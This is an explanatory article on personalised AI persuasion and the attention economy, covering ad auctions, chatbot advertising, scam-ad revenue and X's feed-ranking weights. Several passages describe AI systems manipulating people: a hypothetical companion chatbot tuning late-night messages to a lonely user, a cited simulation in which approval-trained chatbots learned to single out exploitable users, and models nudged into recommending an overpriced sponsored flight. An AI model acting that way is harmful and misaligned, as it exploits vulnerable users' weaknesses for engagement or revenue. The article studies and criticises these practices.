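# Personalised AI persuasion and the harms of the attention economy

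## What does it mean for an AI system to optimise its influence on one person?

Personalised AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what a particular person believes or does, through messages tailored to them. In the attention economy, companies compete for people's time and attention and earn money from it, mostly through advertising. The two are connected because some of the companies that run social media feeds now also run chatbots, and because companies can improve both products by trying something, measuring the response and doing more of what worked. Critics blame feeds for distraction, political hostility and poor mental health among teenagers. Whether systems that talk to each user separately will repeat those harms depends first on what those systems do.

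A companion chatbot, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, could optimise its influence on one user in three steps. The first step is inference. For example, a woman has opened the app after midnight on four of the last five nights, her messages have got shorter, and she has mentioned that her flatmate moved out. From this record the system estimates that she is awake, probably lonely, and likely to answer a message sent now. The second step is variation, in which a language model writes several versions of a notification. One is a notice that her weekly summary is ready, another is a question about how the call with her sister went, and a third is a message that the chatbot has been thinking about what she said last night and hopes she is all right. The third step is measurement, in which the system sends a version and records whether she replies within ten minutes.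 It keeps whichever version gets the most replies and bases the next round on it.

An AI system optimises its influence on one person when it runs this loop with her response as the score. Here the score is based on her replies, and it leaves out whether she slept or felt better in the morning unless somebody decides to measure those things.

Parts of the loop already exist in products. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, Meta was testing chatbots in 2025 that message users first and draw on earlier conversations. The stated aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reported that a bot could write only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could follow up only once. A count of past messages is a much cruder trigger than the late-night loneliness in the example.

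Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, tried to estimate how lonely 88 university students were from two weeks of phone data, such as how long they kept the screen unlocked and how many places they visited. The students also filled in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 8 to 32. The best statistical models were off by an average of 3.29 points at midterm and 3.98 at the end of the semester. The errors would probably be larger for other students, because the researchers picked the most useful handful of 1,064 measurements using the same 88 students on whom they tested the models. A general-purpose language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since superseded) did worse. It was off by 7.4 to 11.1 points when given only one type of phone data, and by 5.2 to 7.2 when also given the same student's earlier data and answers.

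Phone data support a rough guess about how a person feels, and some history with the person improves it. That may be accurate enough for the optimisation loop to work. If the system mistakes a contented night-shift nurse for a lonely one, the result is one ignored notification, and the missing reply helps to correct the estimate. People also tell chatbots directly what a system could only guess from phone sensors.

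### The basic terms

The idea behind the phrase "attention economy" comes from a 1971 essay on designing organisations by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon wrote that information "consumes the attention of its recipients" (quoted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015), so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He was concerned with how to allocate scarce attention sensibly. Companies later found that they could also sell it, chiefly to advertisers.

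Companies can't observe attention directly, so they measure *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, length of conversation and return visits. These measures don't capture why people engage. Someone who watches a video to the end because it shows her how to fix a tap adds the same watch time as someone who finishes it because it enrages him. A *feed algorithm* is the recommendation system that chooses and orders what a user sees on a platform. It might choose which thirty of a thousand new posts to show first, often giving predicted engagement a lot of weight in the ranking.

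In an *A/B test*, a company shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of something and compares what they do. It might give half of an app's users a red badge on the icon and half a grey one, then count how many in each group open the app. A *bandit algorithm* tests several versions at once and, while the test is still running, shows more users the versions that are doing best. *Reinforcement learning* changes the system itself, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

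*Personalisation* means changing a message or selection to fit the information a system has or infers about one person. A charity that mentions dogs to dog owners and cats to cat owners is personalising; when a campaign does the same with voters, it is usually called microtargeting. The information need not come from the person. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, draw on the legal scholar Karen Yeung to point out that platforms also adjust what each user sees based on patterns across the whole population. The woman in the example may never have received anything like version C, but thousands of people with similar records have.

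Researchers often report effects in *standard deviations* (SD) to compare results measured on different scales. An SD measures how much people differ from one another. If exam scores have an SD of 10 points, a tutoring scheme with a moderate effect of 0.5 SD raises scores by 5 points, which moves a student from the middle of the class to above about 69% of it. A very small effect of 0.05 SD raises scores by half a point, which moves the same student to above about 52%.

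### Persuasion and manipulation

In the broad sense, *persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair means or unfair. Susser and colleagues use the word only for the fair kind. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer and commissions will rise, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way she persuades them, because she appeals openly to their own judgement. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them, but they still know what is influencing them. Manipulation, on their account, is hidden influence on people's decisions, and it usually exploits some weakness in how they decide.

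Nobody sees every cause of their own choices, so "hidden" needs a narrower meaning. Susser and colleagues argue that people rely on generally sound assumptions about why something is in front of them. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet assumes that a health ministry wants him to stop. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the picture to move him from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden even though the picture was visible. The same test applies to version C. The woman sees the message but presumably assumes it was sent out of concern, and does not know that it beat two alternatives at getting replies from people who are up late. In *Online Manipulation*, the worrying practices are hidden, exploit a vulnerability and target the individual, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary. The same philosophers argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*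 (2019) that the deeper harm is to autonomy, beyond any money the person loses.

The main objection is that a lot of manipulation happens in plain sight. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, and most people would call them manipulative. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) adds a digital example in which Zaire, who works in online marketing and knows precisely how behavioural targeting works, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises the profit motive and tries to ignore the advertisements, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

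Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows about the pressure is coerced if she cannot resist it, and acts on bad reasons if she can resist but does not. Neither description seems to fit Zaire well. She had a choice, and it is odd to call repeated advertisements a reason. Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim, since a sneaky car salesman would not count as manipulating a buyer who sees through him. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Susser and colleagues mostly assess manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, and a practice can be manipulative even when it fails on a particular buyer.

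Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method shows the person any reasons for it. This closely fits the three-step loop, because a system that selects messages by reply rate alone will pick whichever message gets more replies, whether the reason it gives is good or empty. The definition is broad, though. It also covers parents who coax small children, and Klenk accepts that much manipulation in his sense is permissible.

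When judging real systems, whether influence exploits a person matters more than whether it is hidden. Manipulation is therefore influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, often without their noticing. It is one form of persuasion in the broad sense. Experiments that record a change of opinion frequently don't establish whether manipulation caused it.

### Lasting and passing vulnerabilities

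A vulnerability is a condition that makes a person easier to influence against their interests. Some last for years, such as youth, poverty, chronic loneliness or a poor grasp of technology. Susser and colleagues divide vulnerabilities into those that come from belonging to a disadvantaged group and those that come from a person's own history, personality or habits. They note that the two kinds can compound each other.

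The duration of a vulnerability matters because it determines what data a system needs. A static profile may reveal a lasting vulnerability, but detecting a passing one, such as a bad night or a bill due on Friday, requires fresh data. Passing vulnerabilities can also affect people whom no list of vulnerable groups would include. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that, as Susser and colleagues recount, described how the company could detect when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and how advertisers could reach them at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the feature was for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues also discuss the ride-hailing company Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of an earnings target. They judge this pushy but not manipulative,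 since drivers could recognise the tactic and everyone got much the same treatment. Their verdict would change if Uber had secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills came due.

### Holding attention and changing minds

A system can aim to keep a person using it or to change what she believes or buys. Public debate often conflates these aims. Meta's follow-up messages are an example of the first, since their stated aim was to bring users back. As evidence of the second, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives produced short-term, measurable changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

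Holding a person's attention and persuading her can support each other. An advertiser cannot sell to someone who has closed the app, and a person may listen to a confidant of six months when she would not listen to a stranger. The two goals can also conflict. Agreeing with a person may be the surest way to keep her talking, but it leaves her opinions unchanged. An argument she dislikes may shift her opinion a little and end the conversation. A good advertisement can persuade her in ten seconds and send her to another site.

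For this reason, evidence about one goal is not automatically evidence about the other. An experiment showing that a feed adds twenty minutes to people's daily use does not show that their views changed. Volunteers paid to discuss immigration with a chatbot may give different answers afterwards, but we can't conclude that they would have started the conversation unpaid or come back for another. Inferring one effect from the other requires further argument, and sometimes another experiment.

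### Exploiting a weakness that nobody named

The system in the opening example can target lonely people without a variable called "loneliness". Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of users write short messages after midnight. Version C gets replies from 30% of this group and 8% of everyone else, while version A gets replies from 12% of both groups. A plain A/B test across all users would reject version C, because its overall reply rate is 10.2% against 12% for version A. A system that can choose a version based on the hour and the message length will send C to the late-night group and A to the rest, and reach 13.8%. It has then singled out a group with many lonely people in it, although its records contain only clock times and word counts, and an engineer who searched the code for any mention of vulnerability would find none.

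Something like this seems to happen in advertising. In a Reuters investigation of November 2025, Horwitz and Tham reported from internal Meta documents that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system tries to match advertisements to interests. Some of those clicks presumably come from people who are easy to fool, and the system, which treats all clicks alike, then shows them more scams. A Meta spokesman said that the documents "present a selective view". *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), which followed a panel of users for three months, found that older people and minority groups were especially likely to see scams, clickbait and other advertisements that people object to. For 22% of these advertisements the advertiser had set no specific targeting, so the researchers inferred that Facebook's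 own delivery algorithm played a significant part in the skew. This is good evidence that a skew can arise without an advertiser choosing it, but weaker evidence that the algorithm was exploiting a weakness, since a group may also see more of these advertisements because it is cheaper to reach or spends more time online.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate questions. A system has an incentive to change people when changing them would raise its score and it can do so easily. A recommender, for example, might gain from making its users more predictable, even if its designer never intended this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from simulation, in which chatbots trained on users' approval learned to single out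 the 2% of users who were exploitable.

Whether to call the result manipulation depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden, so a loop that happens to select version C may fall outside their account until someone at the company notices and leaves it running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses almost exactly this case, an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that raise votes, purchases or engagement. It lists several possible verdicts, including these three: dropping the requirement of intent, calling the influence manipulation only in a looser sense, and faulting the designers for not taking enough care to rule such methods out. The third is probably the most useful in practice, because an outsider could check what the company chose to score and whether it ever looked at who was replying at two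 in the morning.

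## Why do companies compete for attention, and who pays?

Companies tend to measure what earns them money, and the largest platforms earn most of theirs from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported about $196 billion of advertising revenue for 2025, nearly 98% of its total. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $295 billion, almost three-quarters of its total. Most people pay neither company for a feed or a search. Advertisers pay instead, and they recover the cost from their customers.

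### How an auction turns attention into money

Each time a space for an ad opens up, the platform runs an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click, and the platform predicts a 1% chance that this user will click on its ad. Showing the ad to a thousand such users should produce ten clicks, so the bid is worth $20 per thousand showings. A meal-kit company bids $5 per click, but its ad has only a 0.3% chance of a click. Its bid is therefore worth $15 per thousand showings, so the shoe shop wins despite bidding less per click.

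In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needs to beat the runner-up. Here that is $15 for ten clicks, or $1.50 each. ChatGPT's ads work roughly this way. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Platforms also adjust the ranking. Meta, for instance, adds a score for ad quality, so an ad that many people hide needs a higher bid to win.

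More time on the platform means more ad auctions. If a feed shows one ad a minute and earns $15 per thousand ads, a user who stays for 40 minutes a day instead of 30 brings in another 15 cents a day, or about $55 a year. The real gain is probably smaller, because advertisers' budgets don't automatically grow when users spend more time scrolling.

Better prediction of which ads users will click can raise a platform's revenue even if users spend no more time on it. Suppose half of users are gardeners, who click on ads for garden tools 1.8% of the time and ads for shoes 0.2% of the time. The other half are runners with the opposite habits, and every advertiser bids $2 per click. A platform that can't tell the groups apart gets ten clicks per thousand showings, worth $20, while one that can gets 18, worth $36. But if only one company sells garden tools, the next most valuable ad to show gardeners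 is a shoe ad worth $4 per thousand showings, and in a second-price auction the platform collects only that $4. Knowing the user therefore raises revenue when several advertisers want the same kind of user, which is one reason platforms work so hard to sign up more advertisers.

More persuasive ads raise both the share of people who click and the share of clickers who buy. If the shoe shop makes $40 on each sale and 5% of clicks lead to a sale, each click is worth $2 to the shop. Suppose a better ad raises the click rate from 1% to 1.2% and the share of clickers who buy from 5% to 6%. The shop can then pay up to $2.40 per click, and its bid is worth $28.80 per thousand showings to the platform, up from $20. Meta therefore gains from training language models to write ad text, even if the ads don't make people spend more time on the platform.

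### When the advertiser is a swindler

The same arithmetic applies to fraud. A fake investment scheme that takes $1,000 from one in every 200 people who click can pay $5 per click, much more than the shoe shop can.

According to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one document that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. It banned advertisers only when its automated systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Users who clicked on one scam ad were likely to see more.

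Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not supply a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He also said that the higher prices were meant to make suspected scammers lose auctions, and that they had slightly reduced Meta's revenue. That is plausible, since a surcharge pushes some bidders out.

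According to another document, which is harder to explain away, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take any action in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit. Even as a forecast, it suggests that managers weighed fraud prevention against the revenue Meta would lose, though it doesn't show that anyone at Meta wanted more fraud.

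### Advertising reaches chatbots

In a 2024 interview quoted by Total Retail, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort". OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or Go, a cheap subscription, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. On 31 August, the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. On 21 October, it said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the ads were available in 89 countries. The business is still small by industry standards, as Meta takes in $1 billion from ads roughly every two days. It also seems to be behind plan. According to The Daily Upside, OpenAI said in April that it expected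 $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. To get there from the August figure, it would have to earn at a rate of about $6 billion a year for the rest of 2026.

Advertisers want to place ads in chatbots because of what people type into them. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* contrasts search ads, which rely on the few words people type to say what they want, with ads in social feeds, which rely on predicting what people will be receptive to. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot may reveal her budget, her dislike of long flights and the two cities she can't choose between before she sees an ad.

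The data used to choose ads varies by place. In the American test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a narrower arrangement, in which ads depend on the current topic, rough location and type of device unless the user opts in to personalisation. Advertisers don't have access to the chats.

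EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to look up possible ads. A language model then reads the chat and nominates candidates. The system checks the ads for relevance, likely engagement and compliance with policy, and an auction decides which one appears and at what price. Another model writes a neutral introduction for it.

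ChatGPT ads may not yet be worth their price. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's, while one known account paid $1.72. That price comes from a single account, and OpenAI gives a more favourable example of a shop whose sales were three times its ad spending. But if Rijo's figures are typical, advertisers will either bid less or expect more effective ads, and OpenAI would presumably rather improve the ads than accept lower bids.

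A chatbot conversation can make money for Meta even if it contains no ads, because it improves the predictions used in later ad auctions. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and may later see ads for boots. It excluded conversations on topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used the chatbot could not opt out.

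Google has been more cautious with its chatbot. It said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026), although it was already putting them in the AI summaries above its search results.

### Who sees the ads in ChatGPT?

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. For the study behind it, the three writers and a fourth researcher created 91 simulated accounts representing users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

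Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for every $10,000. The researchers found no significant link with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out. They couldn't say why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. The result doesn't show that OpenAI targeted poor people, but the company could check for this kind of skew in its own records, which contain far more data than the study's 91 simulated users could provide.

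### Keeping ads apart from answers

OpenAI's main assurance is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says the code and models that choose ads are separate from those that write answers, and that ads appear below the answer with a label. The study using simulated accounts found the ads clearly separated from the text. Confirming that the answers are unaffected would require more than looking at the page, because someone would have to compare answers to the same question with and without an advertiser involved.

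The assurance matters because language models are easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the company deploying them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up work found that a short request for a table undid the steering in twelve models, but few travellers are likely to know to ask for one.

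Even if a company keeps its ad system in separate code, advertising could also influence its model's answers more gradually. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to generate ad revenue. OpenAI says it does not do this. But a company could compare two versions of its answering model and choose the one whose users went on to click more ads. The answers would then drift towards selling without any advertiser changing them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and an outsider would struggle to detect it.

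On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover what that agent says. A label identifies the sponsor, so the influence is less hidden than it would be in a doctored answer. But the agent can respond to each of the user's hesitations, and most ChatGPT campaigns already bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Of the products on the market, this one comes closest to combining the ad auction with a system that optimises its influence on one person. It is not yet known whether it persuades better than an ordinary ad.

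### Does a chatbot with ads need long conversations?

OpenAI says in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Revenue can still rise with use. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), a review of more than 400,000 responses for a marketing company, found ads in about 13% of them. Advertisers initially paid around $60 per thousand showings, according to AdExchanger. At that price and frequency, each extra response would bring in about 0.8 cents on average. The price has probably fallen since, and each response also costs money to produce, so the profit on a heavy user could be small or negative.

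The average also covers wide variation. Prompts about games drew ads only 6.7% of the time in Robinson's count, and the simulated accounts received fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. A chatbot earns most from people who are about to buy something. A feed can put a shoe ad between two holiday photographs, but neither the user nor the shoe company would want that ad under a conversation about a dying parent. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's checks help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. If these checks work, a lonely user's late-night conversation earns OpenAI nothing directly, but it may earn something later if it leads her to come back and ask about a product she wants to buy.

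These rules can change. When ChatGPT's ads launched, OpenAI banned them from appearing near health topics. By August, the company had begun to accept some health and finance advertisers and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

### What pulls the other way

Many advertisers care about where their ads appear. AdExchanger reports that when OpenAI approached clients of Adthena, a company that tracks search ads, most declined because of the high price, the lack of data and the absence of assurances about where their ads would run. OpenAI has since let some advertisers block particular phrases and is developing checks on whether conversations suit their brands. Pressure from advertisers protects users only where their interests match. A bank doesn't want its logo beside a conversation about suicide,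 but it has no particular objection to the user spending four hours on the app. Scammers don't apply even this limited pressure, because they don't care about protecting a brand.

A bad product also loses customers, which can matter more than ad revenue. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed its advertising plans to improve ChatGPT itself, according to PPC Land. Rivals can compete on reputation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in AI, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that they drew a warmer response than OpenAI's own. But Forrester also found that most consumers on its panel would put up with ads in return for free access, which limits the risk of losing customers over ads.

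Companies often say that they care more about long-term satisfaction than time spent, and occasionally they have acted on it. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. He argued that the remaining time would be more valuable. An advertising company can rationally give up minutes today if it expects people to stay for years. But while a company can easily measure this week's minutes with an A/B test, it is hard to connect dissatisfied users who leave two years later to any one decision.

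### What subscriptions change

A company that charges a flat fee and shows no ads earns nothing extra when a subscriber spends more time on its product. Suppose an answer costs half a cent to produce. On a $20 monthly plan, a subscriber who asks 400 questions a month costs the company $2, and one who asks 2,000 costs $10. Both pay $20, so the company makes more money that month from the subscriber who asks fewer questions.

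At the end of the month, however, the subscriber decides whether to renew. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers, found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rises when a company releases a major new model. If a company has 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month, raising yearly retention from 30% to 40% keeps another 100 people, who pay $24,000 over the following year. The company can do this by making the product more useful or by making it a habit, and its retention figures won't distinguish the two. Netflix carried no ads in 2017, but its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said that year that it was competing with sleep for its customers' time.

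Subscriptions also leave most people out. Egan and colleagues estimate that about 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, with the highest rates among younger and richer people. To make money from everyone else, a company has to show them ads or hope that they will subscribe later, and a free user who comes back every evening is a better prospect than one who visits twice a year. Some subscribers see ads too. OpenAI promises that it will always offer a paid plan without ads, but subscribers to its Go plan pay $8 a month and still see them. Companion apps funded by subscriptions rather than ads also have a reason to encourage attachment, because a user who would miss her chatbot is less likely to cancel.

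## How does a feed learn what holds a person's attention?

A feed algorithm predicts what a user will do with each post it could show her, ranks the posts using those predictions, and uses her response to improve its next predictions. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, along with notes that describe the process stage by stage (X, 2026).

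### From thousands of posts to one feed

When a user opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, many of them recent ones from accounts she follows. To find posts by strangers, a model turns her past behaviour into a list of numbers and each post into another list, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted.

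Another model, adapted from the language model Grok, then predicts how likely she is to take each of many actions on each remaining post. She might like it, reply to it, repost it, look at the author's profile or report it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

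score = sum, over all actions, of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

Liking and replying have positive weights, while muting and reporting have negative ones. The feed then adjusts some scores. For example, a stranger's post keeps 75% of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. The fifty highest-scoring posts go through a final check for spam and violence, and about 35 of them reach the user.

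The app then adds what she does to her history, which changes its predictions the next time she opens it. Platforms also retrain their models on all their users' records, so her behaviour slightly changes what similar people see.

X reports that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", so its model learns what each user will respond to from behaviour alone, without engineers writing rules about which subjects people enjoy. People at the company still set the weights that determine which responses matter.

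### How a quarrel gets to the top

According to Social Media Today, in August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43, and reporting a post −234.

Suppose a woman who cycles to work follows two accounts that don't follow her back. One has posted a photograph of a loaf he baked. The other has posted that the police should confiscate the bikes of people who cycle on the pavement. With invented probabilities, and leaving out the other actions, the scores are:

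| Action (weight) | Loaf | Cycling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like (0.5) | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply (5) | 1% → 0.050 | 8% → 0.400 |
| "Not interested" (−43) | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.5% → −0.215 |
| **Score** | **0.107** | **0.205** |

The feed ranks the cycling post first, although she is five times as likely to like the loaf post. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the loaf post would rank first, with a score of 0.062 against −0.155. The negative weight on "not interested" limits how high a post that starts a quarrel can rank. If her chance of tapping that button on the cycling post were above about 0.73%, the loaf post would go first. But someone angry enough to argue with a post probably isn't thinking about the button.

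*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each of these weights multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. After the August release, many people misread the weights and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, so a reply weight ten times that of a like is less extreme than it looks, but it still favours posts that draw unusually many replies.

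### Published weights, 2018 to 2026

Facebook made a similar choice in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty, before adjustments for how close the two people were. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. At least in that case, the weight on anger seems to have done harm without making users more active.

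Twitter first published its weights in 2023. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Under those weights, the cycling post would have scored 1.10 and the loaf 0.235 if negative feedback is left out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that negative feedback also had a high weight. Platforms change their weights often.

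When X released newer code in January 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that it was "redacted" and no use for auditing (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release added the weights. Days later, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led to more of the same (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). He said that X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

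In the code, the boost looks smaller than that. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes replies count four times as much, and it applies only to original posts by people who follow each other. It can still change the order of posts. If the baker and the cyclist followed each other, the loaf post would score 0.257 and rank above the cycling post. Bier published no data to support the claimed reduction. In the August code, a predicted reply to anyone else still had ten times the weight of a like.

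X has kept adjusting the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a release from around the start of December 2026, Mick lists the weights as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". He doesn't give the ordinary reply weight. If it is still 5, the cycling post now leads the loaf by only 0.150 to 0.136. X has also started to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its code, these posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is already in force but couldn't confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule may not affect the cycling post, which provokes replies without asking for them.

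### What people do and what they say they want

The scoring formula relies on *revealed preferences*, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want. *Stated preferences* are what they say they want. Neither is fully reliable. The cyclist may spend twenty minutes arguing about pavements and then wish she had never seen the post. She may also tell a survey that she wants more foreign news and then scroll past it.

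The posts people engage with on social media often differ from the posts they want their feeds to favour. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should favour. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feeds should promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement-ranked feeds.

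In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated where the gap comes from. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, who also filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the researchers infer that the algorithm gave those replies much more weight than likes. The researchers write in Stuff that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

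This study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein told 404 Media that the party difference might arise because X has more right-wing posts to recommend. But Bier, a former insider, blamed the reply predictor when he responded to this study, which makes the researchers' explanation much more credible.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who completed 1,730 sessions in total. In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown the user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through the tweets from both lists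 in random order and judged which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet changed how they felt about each side. The researchers registered their outcomes and analysis plan in advance.

The algorithm amplified anger more than any other emotion. Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological one, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. Anger appeared in 62% of political tweets in the algorithmic feed and 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards the author's political opponents appeared in 46% and 38%. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithmic feed's tweets (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). The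 results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content, so readers' partisan biases probably don't explain them.

These differences are large enough to matter, but most political tweets from accounts that people chose to follow were angry too. The algorithm may have caused part of that anger, since people who write for an audience learn what gets promoted. Comparing two feeds on the same day can't capture this effect.

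Users rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed when asked whether they wanted to see more like them. Across all tweets, they preferred the algorithm's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small gain in satisfaction from a system that has a large effect on how long people stay.

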